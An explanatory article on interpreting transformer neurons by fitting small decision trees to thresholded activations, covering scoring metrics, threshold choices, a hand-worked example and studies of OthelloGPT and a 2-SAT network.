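# Explaining neurons with small decision trees fitted to thresholded activations

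## Neurons, thresholds and decision trees

A neural network uses a series of arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a sentence, an image or the record of a board game, into an output, such as the next word or a legal move. Training sets the numbers used in these steps, but nobody specifies what the intermediate steps are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training. In one of the simpler methods, they pick a neuron, which is a single unit of the network, and record which inputs strongly activate it. They then train a decision tree to predict this from yes/no facts about the input. If the tree is small and predicts well, a person can read it as a hypothesis about what the neuron computes.

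Most of this work uses small networks that perform tasks with known rules, so that people can judge whether a tree makes sense. The clearest example is *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), which fits trees to the neurons of a network that solves 2-SAT, a problem about logical formulas. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does this on a larger scale for a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Both networks are transformers, the design used in today's language models.

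### What a neuron computes

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the input to another, and MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which process each position by itself. At each position an MLP layer receives a list of numbers, x. Its i-th neuron multiplies these by its own weights w_i, sums the products, adds a constant b_i, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

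a_i = f(w_i · x + b_i)

The result, a_i, is the neuron's activation. In the 2-SAT transformer, f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. A second set of weights then scales each activation and feeds it to the rest of the network. A neuron contributes to the output at that position only through its activation. The 2-SAT transformer has 512 neurons in an MLP layer, and OthelloGPT has 2,048.

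The formula is exact but explains very little, because the numbers in x come from earlier layers and have no names. People want an account in terms of the input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define an explanation as an approximation of the function from input to activation. A good one lets a person tell which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. Their definition deliberately leaves out what the network then does with the activation.

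A one-word label ("diagonals", "dogs") is often too coarse to describe what a neuron responds to. In Othello, a player may put a disc on an empty square if an unbroken line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own. A neuron that detects one such move must respond to several facts jointly, such as "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", an example from Singh and colleagues. A decision tree shows that all three conditions have to hold at once, while a list of importance scores, one per square, would show only that C0, D1 and E2 matter.

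### The procedure

The steps hardly vary from study to study. OthelloGPT supplies the details here.

1. Choose the descriptors, the yes/no facts about the input that the tree may test. Singh and colleagues used 320. For each of the 64 squares there is one descriptor for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty", which makes 192; another 64 record where the last move went, and 64 more record which discs it flipped.
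2. Run the network on many inputs and write down the neuron's activation each time. Here the inputs were positions from 6,000 games.
3. Threshold the activation: choose a cut-off and replace the number by one bit, on if the activation exceeds the cut-off and off if not. The neuron "fires" on the inputs where the bit is on.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the bit from the descriptors, under a limit on its size. Singh and colleagues allowed at most four tests in a row and required at least 50 examples at every end point.
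5. Score the tree on inputs that played no part in fitting it. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on this separation, since otherwise a tree can earn a high score by fitting accidents of its own training data.
6. Read the tree as a rule.

The first step, choosing the descriptors, constrains all the others. A tree can only combine the descriptors it is given, so it may score badly either because the neuron follows no short rule or because it follows one that the descriptors cannot express briefly. For example, if the Othello descriptors were "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours", the single fact "D1 is theirs" would become "black is to move AND D1 is white, OR white is to move AND D1 is black". A tree would then need three tests instead of one, and the same neuron would look more complicated.

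### Reading a tree as a rule

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions. It starts at a root, and each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, which gives a prediction. The learning algorithm adds questions one at a time, choosing the one that best separates the inputs where the neuron fires from the rest. For the Othello rule above, the first question is whether C0 is blank, the second is whether D1 is theirs, and the third is whether E2 is mine. The prediction is "fires" if all three answers are yes, and "does not fire" as soon as one is no.

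That tree has four leaves and three tests. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path, here three, and a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. Researchers limit either the number of leaves or the depth. Palumbo and colleagues set a leaf limit, the largest number of leaves a tree may have. Singh and colleagues limited depth to four, which allows up to sixteen leaves.

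A tree can be turned into a formula by joining the answers along each path that ends in a "fires" leaf with AND, then joining the paths with OR. The resulting formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, describe the same conversion, followed by a step that removes redundant conditions. Singh and colleagues simplify further by replacing "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty" with "E2 is mine" when both appear in a path.

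Limits on leaves and limits on depth exclude different rules. An AND of k facts needs k tests in a row and so k + 1 leaves. A limit of four leaves therefore allows an AND of at most three facts, while a depth limit of four allows at most four. An OR can need more leaves than its formula suggests. The formula "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" has only four facts, but its smallest tree has seven leaves, because the tests for C and D must appear twice, once where A is false and once where A is true and B is false. So a neuron's rule may still be short when written as a formula, even if its tree exceeds the leaf limit.

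### Scoring the prediction

Compare the tree's prediction with the thresholded activation on each held-out input. A true positive (TP) is an input where the tree predicts firing and the neuron fires; a false positive (FP) is a false alarm; a false negative (FN) is a firing that the tree misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the tree's "fires" predictions that are right. Recall is the share of actual firings that the tree predicts. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies close to the lower one when they differ a lot.

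Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the tree and neuron agree, is misleading here because many neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, a single-leaf tree that always predicts "does not fire" is 99% accurate, but it explains nothing and its F1 is zero. A tree that catches 80 of the 100 firings and raises 40 false alarms is 99.4% accurate, which is barely higher. Its precision of 0.67, recall of 0.80 and F1 of 0.73 give a fair picture of how well it predicts when the neuron fires.

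Precision or recall alone can also mislead. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, since every image that fires the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it excludes the cat. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. By the formula above, F1 is 0.67 for "animal", 0.8 for "dog" and 1 for "pet", so the correct explanation scores highest.

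They then turned the example into two general tests. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A usable metric should fall in both cases. Five of the 18 metrics they tried passed, including F1, but accuracy did not. For example, for the neuron with 100 firings, deleting half the labels of a perfect explanation lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU), which equals TP / (TP + FP + FN), also passed. It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

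F1 also has a weakness, because its baseline rises with the neuron's firing rate. A tree with a single leaf that always predicts "fires" has perfect recall and a precision equal to the firing rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.02 for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs and 0.67 for one that fires on half of them. An F1 of 0.7 is therefore a meaningful result for the first neuron but barely an improvement on the baseline for the second.

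### Where to put the threshold

The cut-off determines when a neuron counts as firing, and researchers choose it in several ways. Palumbo and colleagues use 0.5 for every neuron. Singh and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its activation exceeds a tenth of its highest value in the training data. Oikarinen and colleagues use a top quantile, so only the inputs with the highest activations count. In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) count a ReLU neuron as firing when its output is above zero, a natural cut-off because the output is either exactly zero or positive.

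These four do not estimate the same quantity. For example, a hypothetical ReLU neuron with a maximum activation of 6 might have an activation of zero on 70% of inputs, between 0 and 0.5 on 20%, between 0.5 and 0.6 on 2%, and above 0.6 on the remaining 8%.

| Kind of threshold | Cut-off for the invented neuron | Share of inputs on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the unit (Mouton and Davel) | 0 | 30% |
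| Fixed value (Palumbo and colleagues) | 0.5 | 10% |
| Share of the maximum (Singh and colleagues) | 0.6 | 8% |
| Top quantile, here the top 1% | wherever the top 1% begins | 1% |

A tree for the top row has to account for every weak response, while one for the bottom row has to find what distinguishes the strongest responses from other strong ones, which may be a different property. Suppose this neuron exceeds 0.5 exactly when an image shows water, which happens on 10% of inputs. With the fixed threshold of 0.5, the one-test tree "water" is perfect. With the top 1% as the target, the same tree for the same neuron still has a recall of 1, but its precision drops to 0.1 because nine in ten water images now count as false alarms.

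Each way of setting the threshold has a practical drawback. A fixed value makes sense when neurons share a scale, but ReLU activations have no upper bound, so their scales can differ widely. A fraction of the maximum activation adapts to each neuron, but a single outlier input can raise the threshold. A quantile gives every neuron the same firing rate, which makes scores easier to compare across neurons, but that rate may not suit every neuron.

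González and colleagues point out that reducing a continuous range to two values discards much of the information. They therefore retrain the network until its neurons are nearly all-or-nothing, so that one threshold per neuron is enough. This works, but the network they explain is somewhat different from the one they started with. As an alternative, Singh and colleagues fit regression trees, which predict the activation itself, in addition to trees that predict on or off. They divide the regression trees' leaves into "on" and "off" only after fitting, at the point that leaves the least variation within each group.

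### Predicting a neuron and replacing it

F1 measures predictive fidelity, which is how well the tree predicts when the neuron fires. A tree can have a high F1 even if the network makes little use of the neuron, or uses only some part of its activation that the threshold has discarded. Substitution fidelity measures how little the network's output changes when the tree's prediction replaces the neuron and the rest of the network runs as before.

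Palumbo and colleagues make the distinction precise with four conditions that an interpretation of a network should meet. The two equivalence conditions require the interpretation to produce the same internal states as the network on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The two replaceability conditions require the network's final output to stay the same on all but a fraction ε of inputs when parts of the interpretation replace parts of the network. Each pair covers both single components and chains of components, because small errors can accumulate along a chain. They measure ε separately for each condition because none of the four values follows from the others.

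Substituting a tree for a neuron, unlike predicting when the neuron fires, requires choosing what number "fires" stands for, because the tree outputs a bit and the network needs a number. A poor choice can spoil the result even when every bit is right. Substitution also needs an ablation as a baseline, in which researchers set the neuron to zero, or to its average activation, and measure how much the network's performance drops. If it doesn't drop, any tree, even a useless one, will pass the substitution test for that neuron.

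### Origins in rule extraction

Researchers were already converting trained networks into if-then rules in the 1990s, a practice called rule extraction. Pedagogical methods learn rules only from the network's inputs and outputs, while decompositional methods derive them from the individual neurons inside. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended decompositional extraction to networks with several hidden layers. It built on CRED, an algorithm that Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with a single hidden layer.

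DeepRED works backwards from the output. It first fits a tree that predicts the output from cut-offs on the neurons of the last hidden layer. For each cut-off in that tree, such as "neuron 2 is above 0.5", it fits a new tree on the layer before, and it repeats this until it reaches the input. It then merges all the rules into one set. The merging takes a lot of computation, and about 46% of the runs exceeded their memory or time limits. Correct rules can also be hard to read. The exact rule set for a network that computes the parity of eight bits has 128 rules of eight conditions each.

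*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) proposed fitting one decision tree per neuron. Wang, Wang and Tang did this for whole networks in *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020). They thresholded every neuron's activation at 0.5, fitted a tree to predict each neuron from the layer below, and linked the trees layer by layer without merging them. The linked trees matched the network's answer on about 90% of test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 31% from CIFAR-10 (colour photographs).

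Those trees were mostly allowed to grow to a height of 20, and above the first layer they used other neurons as descriptors. They were meant to stand in for the whole network. The newer studies keep each tree small and let it test only facts about the input, so that it makes sense by itself.

### Trees that take neurons as inputs

Feature-Guided Analysis uses trees in the opposite direction, testing neuron activations to predict a property of the input. A typical rule is that the property is present if the activation of neuron 15 in layer 2 is at most 0.68 and that of neuron 9 in the same layer is at most 0.34. Mouton and Davel's trees also work in this direction, predicting an image's class from the on/off states of a layer. Such a tree can show that a layer carries the information "this digit contains a circle", but it doesn't explain when any one neuron fires, even if its predictions are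 perfect.

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on MNIST and on images of lymphoma tissue. For each property, they considered only leaves whose training images all had the same label for that property, and kept the rule from the leaf with the most images. On MNIST, these rules had an average test precision of 99.6% and an average recall of 60.3%, but they averaged 23 conditions, which makes them hard to read as explanations.

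The low recall comes largely from keeping a single leaf. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) joined up to ten such rules with OR and reported 25.76% more test recall on MNIST, with 0.89% less precision. They also proved that the recalls of rules from one tree add up, because an input can reach only one leaf. Likewise, when a tree predicts whether a neuron fires, each "fires" leaf adds its own share of the recall and its own false alarms.

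## One neuron worked by hand, from one leaf to five

This example uses an invented neuron and round numbers so that the counts are easy to check. It has 1,600 inputs, 200 for each of the eight true/false combinations of three descriptors, A, B and C. The neuron roughly follows the rule "C, or both A and B". It fires on 180 of every 200 inputs where the rule holds and on 10 of every 200 where it doesn't. The rule holds in five of the eight combinations: the four where C is true, and the one where only A and B are true. The neuron therefore fires 5 × 180 + 3 × 10 = 930 times.

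### Choosing the first split

Most tree-learning algorithms are greedy. At each step they add the test that helps most right away, and they never go back to revise it. To compare tests they need a measure of how mixed a group of inputs is. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the manual of a standard Python library, gives the common choice, Gini impurity. If the neuron fires on a share p of the inputs in a group, the impurity is

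H = 2p(1 − p)

A group's impurity is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from it, with the first put back before the second is drawn, differ in whether they fire the neuron. It is 0 when all or none of the inputs fire the neuron and peaks at 0.5 when half do. To score a test, the algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes, and picks the test with the lowest average.

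Before any split, p is 930/1,600 = 0.581 and H is 0.487. Splitting on C gives one group with 720 firings in 800 inputs (H = 0.180) and another with 210 in 800 (H = 0.387). The average impurity is 0.284, a drop of 0.203. Splitting on A gives groups with 550 and 380 firings in 800, and the impurity drops by only 0.023. B gives the same drop as A because the rule is symmetric in A and B, so C is clearly the best first split.

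### Growing the tree under a leaf limit

Once the tree has two leaves, the algorithm must also choose which one to split next. With a leaf limit, the method in scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier* grows the tree best-first: it finds the best available split for every leaf and carries out the one that lowers the impurity of the whole tree the most. For a leaf with N_t of the N inputs, that drop is

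(N_t / N) × (H_t − (N_L / N_t) H_L − (N_R / N_t) H_R)

where L and R are the two new leaves. The factor N_t / N prevents the algorithm from spending its few leaves on tiny groups.

In the leaf where C is true, splitting on A or B doesn't help, because the neuron fires on 360 of the 400 inputs on each side of either split. In the leaf where C is false, splitting on A gives two groups of 400 inputs, and the neuron fires on 190 in one and 20 in the other. This lowers the leaf's impurity from 0.387 to 0.297, and since the leaf holds half the inputs, the tree's impurity drops by 0.045. Splitting on B would lower it by the same amount. scikit-learn breaks such ties at random, so suppose it picks A.

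The next split is on B, in the leaf where C is false and A is true. It turns 190 firings in 400 inputs into 180 in 200 and 10 in 200. Each leaf predicts whatever the majority of its inputs do, which gives these results:

| Leaves | Split added | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 | Drop in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 930 | 670 | 0 | 0.735 | n/a |
| 2 | C | 720 | 80 | 210 | 0.832 | 0.203 |
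| 3 | A, where C is false | 720 | 80 | 210 | 0.832 | 0.045 |
| 4 | B, where C is false and A is true | 900 | 100 | 30 | 0.933 | 0.090 |
| 5 | any that remains | 900 | 100 | 30 | 0.933 | 0 |

The single leaf predicts "fires" for every input, so its score of 0.735 is the baseline for a neuron that fires on 58% of inputs. The tree with two leaves raises precision from 0.58 to 0.90 but misses 210 firings. The fourth leaf recovers 180 of those firings but adds 20 false alarms.

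### Why F1 stalls at three leaves

The third leaf doesn't change F1 because it doesn't change any prediction. Before the split on A, the leaf for "C is false" predicted "does not fire". The split divides that leaf into two, and the neuron fires on 47.5% of inputs in one and 5% in the other. Both rates are below half, so both new leaves also predict "does not fire". F1 stays the same after any split whose two leaves keep their parent's prediction.

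The split is still useful because it gathers 190 of the 210 missed firings into a group of 400 inputs, where B can then pick most of them out. It lowers the Gini impurity but doesn't change the number of errors in this part of the tree, which is 210 before the split and 190 + 20 = 210 after it. This is a good reason to grow trees by impurity even when the final score depends only on the predictions.

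F1 can rise again after a step that leaves it unchanged, so someone who added leaves only until it stopped rising would stop at two and wrongly conclude that the neuron detects C. Requiring a minimum drop in impurity can cause the same mistake. If the minimum were 0.05, the algorithm would reject the split on A, which lowers impurity by only 0.045, and never reach the split on B, which lowers it by twice as much.

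It is safer to fit several sizes beyond the first flat step, or to grow a large tree and then prune it. Cost-complexity pruning, which scikit-learn also offers, compares the impurity a whole branch removes with the number of leaves it adds. Here the two splits below "C is false" together reduce impurity by 0.135, or 0.068 per extra leaf, so pruning keeps both or removes both.

Majority labels also contribute to the flat step, because they minimise errors rather than maximise F1. The leaf with 190 firings in 400 inputs is 11 firings short of a "fires" label. Labelling it "fires" anyway would increase the tree's errors from 290 to 310 but raise F1 from 0.832 to 0.854. In general, switching a leaf to "fires" raises F1 if the leaf's firing rate is more than half the tree's current F1.

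This matters more for neurons that fire rarely. If a neuron fires on 1% of all inputs, a leaf where it fires on 40% is informative, but the majority label is still "does not fire". The scikit-learn documentation recommends balancing the two classes before fitting. With "balanced" weights, a leaf predicts "fires" whenever its firing rate exceeds the neuron's overall rate. This improves recall, but it can also create many false alarms, because even a leaf with a firing rate of 2% would be labelled "fires".

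### Why F1 stalls again at five leaves

After four leaves, no further split on A, B or C separates inputs with different firing rates. The rate is 90% wherever the rule holds and 5% wherever it doesn't. The algorithm can still add a fifth leaf, because scikit-learn's default minimum for the drop in impurity is zero and it accepts a split that only equals the minimum. In real data, the drop would rarely be exactly zero, and sampling noise would decide where the fifth leaf went.

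This time, splitting further after the flat step wouldn't help. Even a tree with eight leaves, one for each combination of the three descriptors, would make the same 100 false alarms and miss the same 30 firings. No other way of labelling the eight combinations has a higher F1, since dropping one with a 90% firing rate or adding one with a 5% rate would lower it. These three descriptors can't explain the remaining 130 errors, although a missing descriptor might explain some of them.

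The steps from two to three leaves and from four to five look identical in the F1 column, but in this example impurity drops by 0.045 at the first step and not at all at the second.

### What four leaves can express

A leaf limit of four allows three tests, which can be arranged in only two ways. In a chain, each test follows one answer to the test before, so the depth is three. Chains can express an AND or an OR of three descriptors, or a mixture such as "C, or both A and B". In a balanced tree, each answer to the first test leads to another test, so the depth is two. Balanced trees can express rules of the form "if C then A, otherwise B".

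An OR of k descriptors needs k + 1 leaves, just as an AND does. The reason is that "A or B or C" is false only when all three are false, so a tree for the OR is a tree for an AND of negations with the labels swapped. Other rules that are just as easy to put into words can need more:

| Rule | Leaves in the smallest tree |
|---|---|
| A and B and C | 4 |
| A or B or C | 4 |
| C, or both A and B | 4 |
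| If C then A, otherwise B | 4 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 4 |
| At least two of A, B and C | 6 |
| Both A and B, or both C and D | 7 |
| An odd number of A, B and C | 8 |

Even when a rule fits within the limit, greedy growth may fail to find it. The classic case is exclusive-or, "exactly one of A and B". Suppose another invented neuron follows this rule on 400 inputs, 100 for each combination of A and B. Splitting on A leaves 100 firings in 200 inputs on each side. The impurity is 0.5 before and after, so the split gains nothing, and the same is true of B. Now add an irrelevant descriptor D that is true for 200 inputs, 104 of which fire the neuron. Splitting on D lowers the impurity by 0.0008, so the greedy algorithm chooses D first. A tree that starts with D needs eight leaves to express the rule, four on each side, while a tree that starts with A needs only four.

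So if a greedy tree with four leaves has a low F1, another tree of the same size might still fit the neuron well. Some algorithms search for the best tree directly and would find the exclusive-or. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, note that these algorithms typically scale poorly to large datasets, and many of the underlying optimisation problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case. This is a serious obstacle for OthelloGPT, where a single layer has 2,048 neurons and each needs its own tree.

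### From the tree to a formula

The four-leaf tree for the first invented neuron has two "fires" leaves. One path ends as soon as C is true. The other requires C to be false, A to be true and B to be true. Joining them gives

C OR (NOT C AND A AND B)

The NOT C is unnecessary. If C is true, the first part already makes the whole formula true, so the second part matters only when C is false. Removing it leaves

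C OR (A AND B)

which is the rule behind the neuron. The five-leaf tree gives the same result. If its extra split is on A where C is true, its formula is (C AND A) OR (C AND NOT A) OR (NOT C AND A AND B). The first two parts combine into C, and the rest simplifies as before.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) automates this step with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas. The algorithm lists every combination for which the tree predicts "fires" and repeatedly merges pairs that differ in a single descriptor. It then keeps the smallest set of merged terms that covers every listed combination. Here the four combinations with C true merge into the term C. The combination where only A and B are true merges with the one where all three are true to give "A AND B". The method becomes slow when there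 are many descriptors, but a small tree tests only a few.

McTavish and colleagues simplify the "does not fire" leaves in the same way. For this neuron they get (NOT C AND NOT A) OR (NOT C AND NOT B). This expression is useful for checking whether the rule correctly excludes an input.

The shortest formula can omit a set of conditions that is enough to predict firing. The rule "if C then A, otherwise B" becomes (C AND A) OR (NOT C AND B). If A and B are both true, the prediction is "fires" whatever C is, but neither term shows this. McTavish and colleagues therefore also use a longer version, the Blake canonical form, which lists every minimal set of conditions that is enough for the prediction.

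### Different trees for the same function

The choice between A and B for the third leaf was arbitrary. If B had come first, the final tree would have tested C, then B, then A, and made the same prediction on every input. McTavish and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent, and prove that two trees are equivalent if and only if their simplified formulas match.

This makes the order of tests poor evidence about a neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum, not a sequence of tests in which C comes first, then A, and B only if necessary, as a person reading the tree might think. Importance scores based on the drops in impurity have the same problem. In the first tree, C accounts for 60% of the total drop, A for 13% and B for 27%. If the coin toss goes the other way, A and B swap scores, although they have identical roles in the rule. McTavish and colleagues show the same reversal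 for an AND of two variables. They also fitted three equivalent trees to an AND of ten variables. The importance of each variable varied widely between trees, and some necessary variables scored close to zero.

The mix of inputs also affects whether greedy growth puts C at the top, and therefore how many leaves the tree needs. Suppose C is true for only 5% of inputs instead of half, while A and B remain as common as before and the firing rates stay at 90% and 5%. Splitting on A now lowers the impurity by 0.082 and splitting on C by only 0.039, so the tree starts with A (or B, which ties with it). The neuron's rule is the same, but a tree that starts with A needs five leaves to express it, so a limit of four leaves would now exclude the correct answer.

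To find out how common equivalent trees are, McTavish and colleagues collected every tree of depth three or less that scored nearly as well as the best one. On COMPAS, a dataset about re-arrest after prison, there were 12,785 such trees on average. Removing those that ended a path with a pointless split, like the split on A in the three-leaf tree above, left 3,913, and counting equivalent trees only once left 2,135. On a dataset about whether people accept coupons, the same steps reduced 666 trees to 136 and then to 55.

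Simplifying each tree to a formula removes the duplicates, but it doesn't help us choose among the remaining 2,135 functions, which all predict about equally well. People's behaviour is noisier than that of many neurons, so these numbers may not carry over to neurons. Still, a high F1 for one tree does not rule out a different rule that would score just as high.

### Leaves, depth and readability

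Each leaf is one rule, so the number of leaves measures how much a person must read to understand the whole tree. Depth is the number of conditions in the longest rule, which is the most that someone must check to explain one prediction. Upadhya and Cohen make a similar distinction, noting that deeper trees give longer explanations of individual predictions. Trees of the same depth can have different numbers of leaves. For example, a chain with four leaves and a full tree with eight both have a depth of three.

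The choice of descriptors affects the size of a tree, so leaf counts are comparable only between trees that use the same kinds of tests. Upadhya and Cohen let each test apply a flexible curve to one variable, which reduces a tree from six tests to two in a toy example. *Literati* (2026) reports that, with tests of this kind, trees with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of ordinary trees with 40 on a dataset about rice. In both cases, part of the complexity has moved from the tree into the tests, which a person still has to read.

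In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people, mostly students and data-mining researchers, up to 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that classified animals. Over 90% of those who compared a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 found the smaller one easier to understand. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. People had little preference between two trees with nine leaves each, even though one was twice as deep. This supports limiting leaves instead of depth, at least if the aim is to make the whole tree readable.

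For individual questions, the depth of the leaf a person had to reach mattered most. When people classified an animal, deeper leaves significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons. So a large tree can still be easy to use if the common cases end near the top, as they do for the invented neuron, where half the inputs need only the test on C.

Piltaver and colleagues also found that people took longer to check negated statements and made more mistakes on them, and that negation had a larger effect than extra leaves or depth. This favours the simplified formula "C OR (A AND B)" over the tree's path, which includes "NOT C".

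Understanding a neuron is probably harder than most of the tasks in the study. Participants classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, but when they had to use the tree to discover an unusual property of a class, they were right only 72.8% of the time, and the students 64%. The second task is closer to reading a tree as a hypothesis about a neuron. The animals were also familiar, so participants could use what they already knew, which is rarely possible with a neuron.

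## Four-leaf trees for the neurons of a 2-SAT solver

Unlike the invented neurons above, real neurons have no known rule to check a tree against. But the 2-SAT network that Palumbo and colleagues trained is small enough to trace how each neuron affects the output. They posted the study in 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### The problem and the network

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by AND. Each clause joins two literals with OR, and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The task is to decide whether any assignment does. For example, take

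(x0 OR x1) AND (NOT x0 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2)

Three variables have eight possible assignments. We write each as three letters, so TFT means x0 is true, x1 is false and x2 is true. Only TFT and FTF satisfy this formula. The other six each break at least one clause. For example, FFT breaks the first, TTF the second and TTT the third. Adding the clause (NOT x0 OR NOT x2) would rule out TFT, and adding (x0 OR x2) would rule out FTF, so with both added, no assignment would satisfy the formula.

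Fast algorithms for 2-SAT treat a clause such as (NOT x0 OR x2) as "if x0 then x2" and follow chains of these implications. Trying every assignment is slower but practical when there are few variables. For example, five variables have only 32 assignments.

The network takes formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, x0 to x4. Each clause has four tokens (two brackets and two literals), and a colon follows the last clause. The network outputs SAT or UNSAT at the colon. It has two blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Its training does not specify which method to use. The network answers 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

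According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first block only parses the formula. At the position of each clause's second literal, it produces a representation of the whole clause. To identify the clause, they computed a standard representation for each of the 100 ordered pairs of literals, using formulas that repeat one clause ten times, and looked for the closest match. The colon's attention in this block is spread nearly evenly over all 41 tokens, so it picks up almost no specific information. The second block must therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

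The attention layer of the second block has four heads, separate attention mechanisms that run in parallel. Each head favours clauses with certain literals; one favours negated literals, x0 and x3. Palumbo and colleagues warn against reading much into these preferences, which they think obscure the algorithm. The pattern is easier to understand one step later, in the activations of the MLP neurons.

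### From 512 neurons to 34

The network gives every possible output token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The UNSAT logit is almost exactly the negative of the SAT logit, and the larger of the two is well above every other token's logit, so the sign of the SAT logit determines the answer.

The attention layer of the second block also contributes to this logit directly, bypassing the MLP neurons. On the formulas that Palumbo and colleagues analysed, this contribution was always negative but above −6. Without the MLP layer, then, the network would always answer UNSAT. It answers SAT only when the neurons raise the logit enough.

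Only 34 of the 512 neurons have a significant effect on the answer. Palumbo and colleagues call them the evaluating neurons. Each unit of activation in any of them raises the SAT logit by more than 2.9. Since a ReLU activation is never negative, none of the 34 can lower that logit, and the network answers UNSAT when their activations are too low.

The researchers estimate that an activation above 2 in any one of the 34 evaluating neurons is enough to produce SAT, so the last step works roughly like an OR over them. But many activations are weaker. One plotted neuron averages about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF satisfies, and several such neurons may have to act together. The cut-off for "fires" is only 0.5, where a neuron is certain to add only about 1.5 units, so a neuron that fires contributes to the answer SAT but may not be enough to produce it alone.

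### One descriptor for each assignment

The trees can test 32 descriptors, one for each assignment to the five variables. The descriptor φ[TTTTT] is true if setting all five variables to true satisfies the formula φ, and the other 31 are defined the same way. If a formula doesn't use x4, descriptors that differ only in their last letter, which gives the value of x4, have the same truth value.

With these descriptors, "the formula is satisfiable" is an OR of all 32, and exhaustive search checks them one by one. Choosing them therefore builds in a guess about the network's method. Each descriptor also depends on many possible clauses. TTTTT violates any clause made of two negated literals, and with five variables there are ten such clauses, ignoring order and excluding clauses that use one variable twice. A tree that could only test whether a particular clause is present would need at least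 eleven leaves to express φ[TTTTT], while a tree using the assignment descriptors needs two.

All 32 descriptors are false for every unsatisfiable formula, so a tree sends all unsatisfiable formulas to the same leaf, however many leaves it has. If a neuron fires on only some of these formulas, no tree built from these descriptors can separate them from the rest.

The descriptors also overlap. Suppose each clause pairs two different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. A given assignment then breaks a clause one time in four, so it satisfies all ten clauses with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%. But if TTTTT satisfies the formula, the chance that TTTTF does too is 24%, because the two assignments break many of the same clauses. For FFFFF, which differs from TTTTT in every variable, the chance is under 2%. The network's real formulas may follow a different distribution,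 but if two assignments differ in only one variable and few clauses contain it, they will still tend to either both satisfy the formula or both fail.

If three assignments satisfy a 2-SAT formula, so does the assignment that takes the majority value for each variable. If this majority assignment broke a clause, each of the clause's two literals would be true in at most one of the three original assignments, so at least one of the three would make both literals false and break the clause too. For example, if a tree has already tested TTTTT, FTTFT and TFTFT and found that all three satisfy the formula, testing TTTFT adds no information, because it must satisfy the formula too.

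### Reading a neuron as an OR

The simplest interpretation of an evaluating neuron uses its mean activations. An assignment goes on the neuron's list if the neuron's mean activation over the formulas that the assignment satisfies exceeds 0.5. Under this interpretation, the neuron fires if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula.

This reading fits well with exhaustive search, in which each neuron checks several assignments and the last step combines the results. The averages also give it some support. For each of the 32 assignments, Palumbo and colleagues found at least one neuron that raises the SAT logit by an average of 2.9 units or more when that assignment satisfies the formula. Each neuron responds strongly to only some of the satisfiable formulas.

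But a high average doesn't mean the neuron always responds. Whenever a neuron had a high average for some assignment, the researchers could find a formula that the assignment satisfies but for which the neuron was not active enough. So the OR fails as a strict rule for every evaluating neuron.

Averaging can also add irrelevant assignments to the list. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 2.5 when TTTTT satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. On random formulas of the kind described above, TTTTT satisfies 24% of the formulas that TTTTF satisfies, so the neuron's mean activation on those formulas is 0.6. This is above the cut-off, as are the means for the other four assignments that differ from TTTTT in one variable. The OR reading would therefore list six assignments when only one matters. It would have a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36. A tree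 with the single test φ[TTTTT] would have an F1 of 1.

The tree does better here because fitting it measures what each descriptor adds once the others are known. TTTTF looks informative before the first split, but it has no predictive value after the tree has tested TTTTT.

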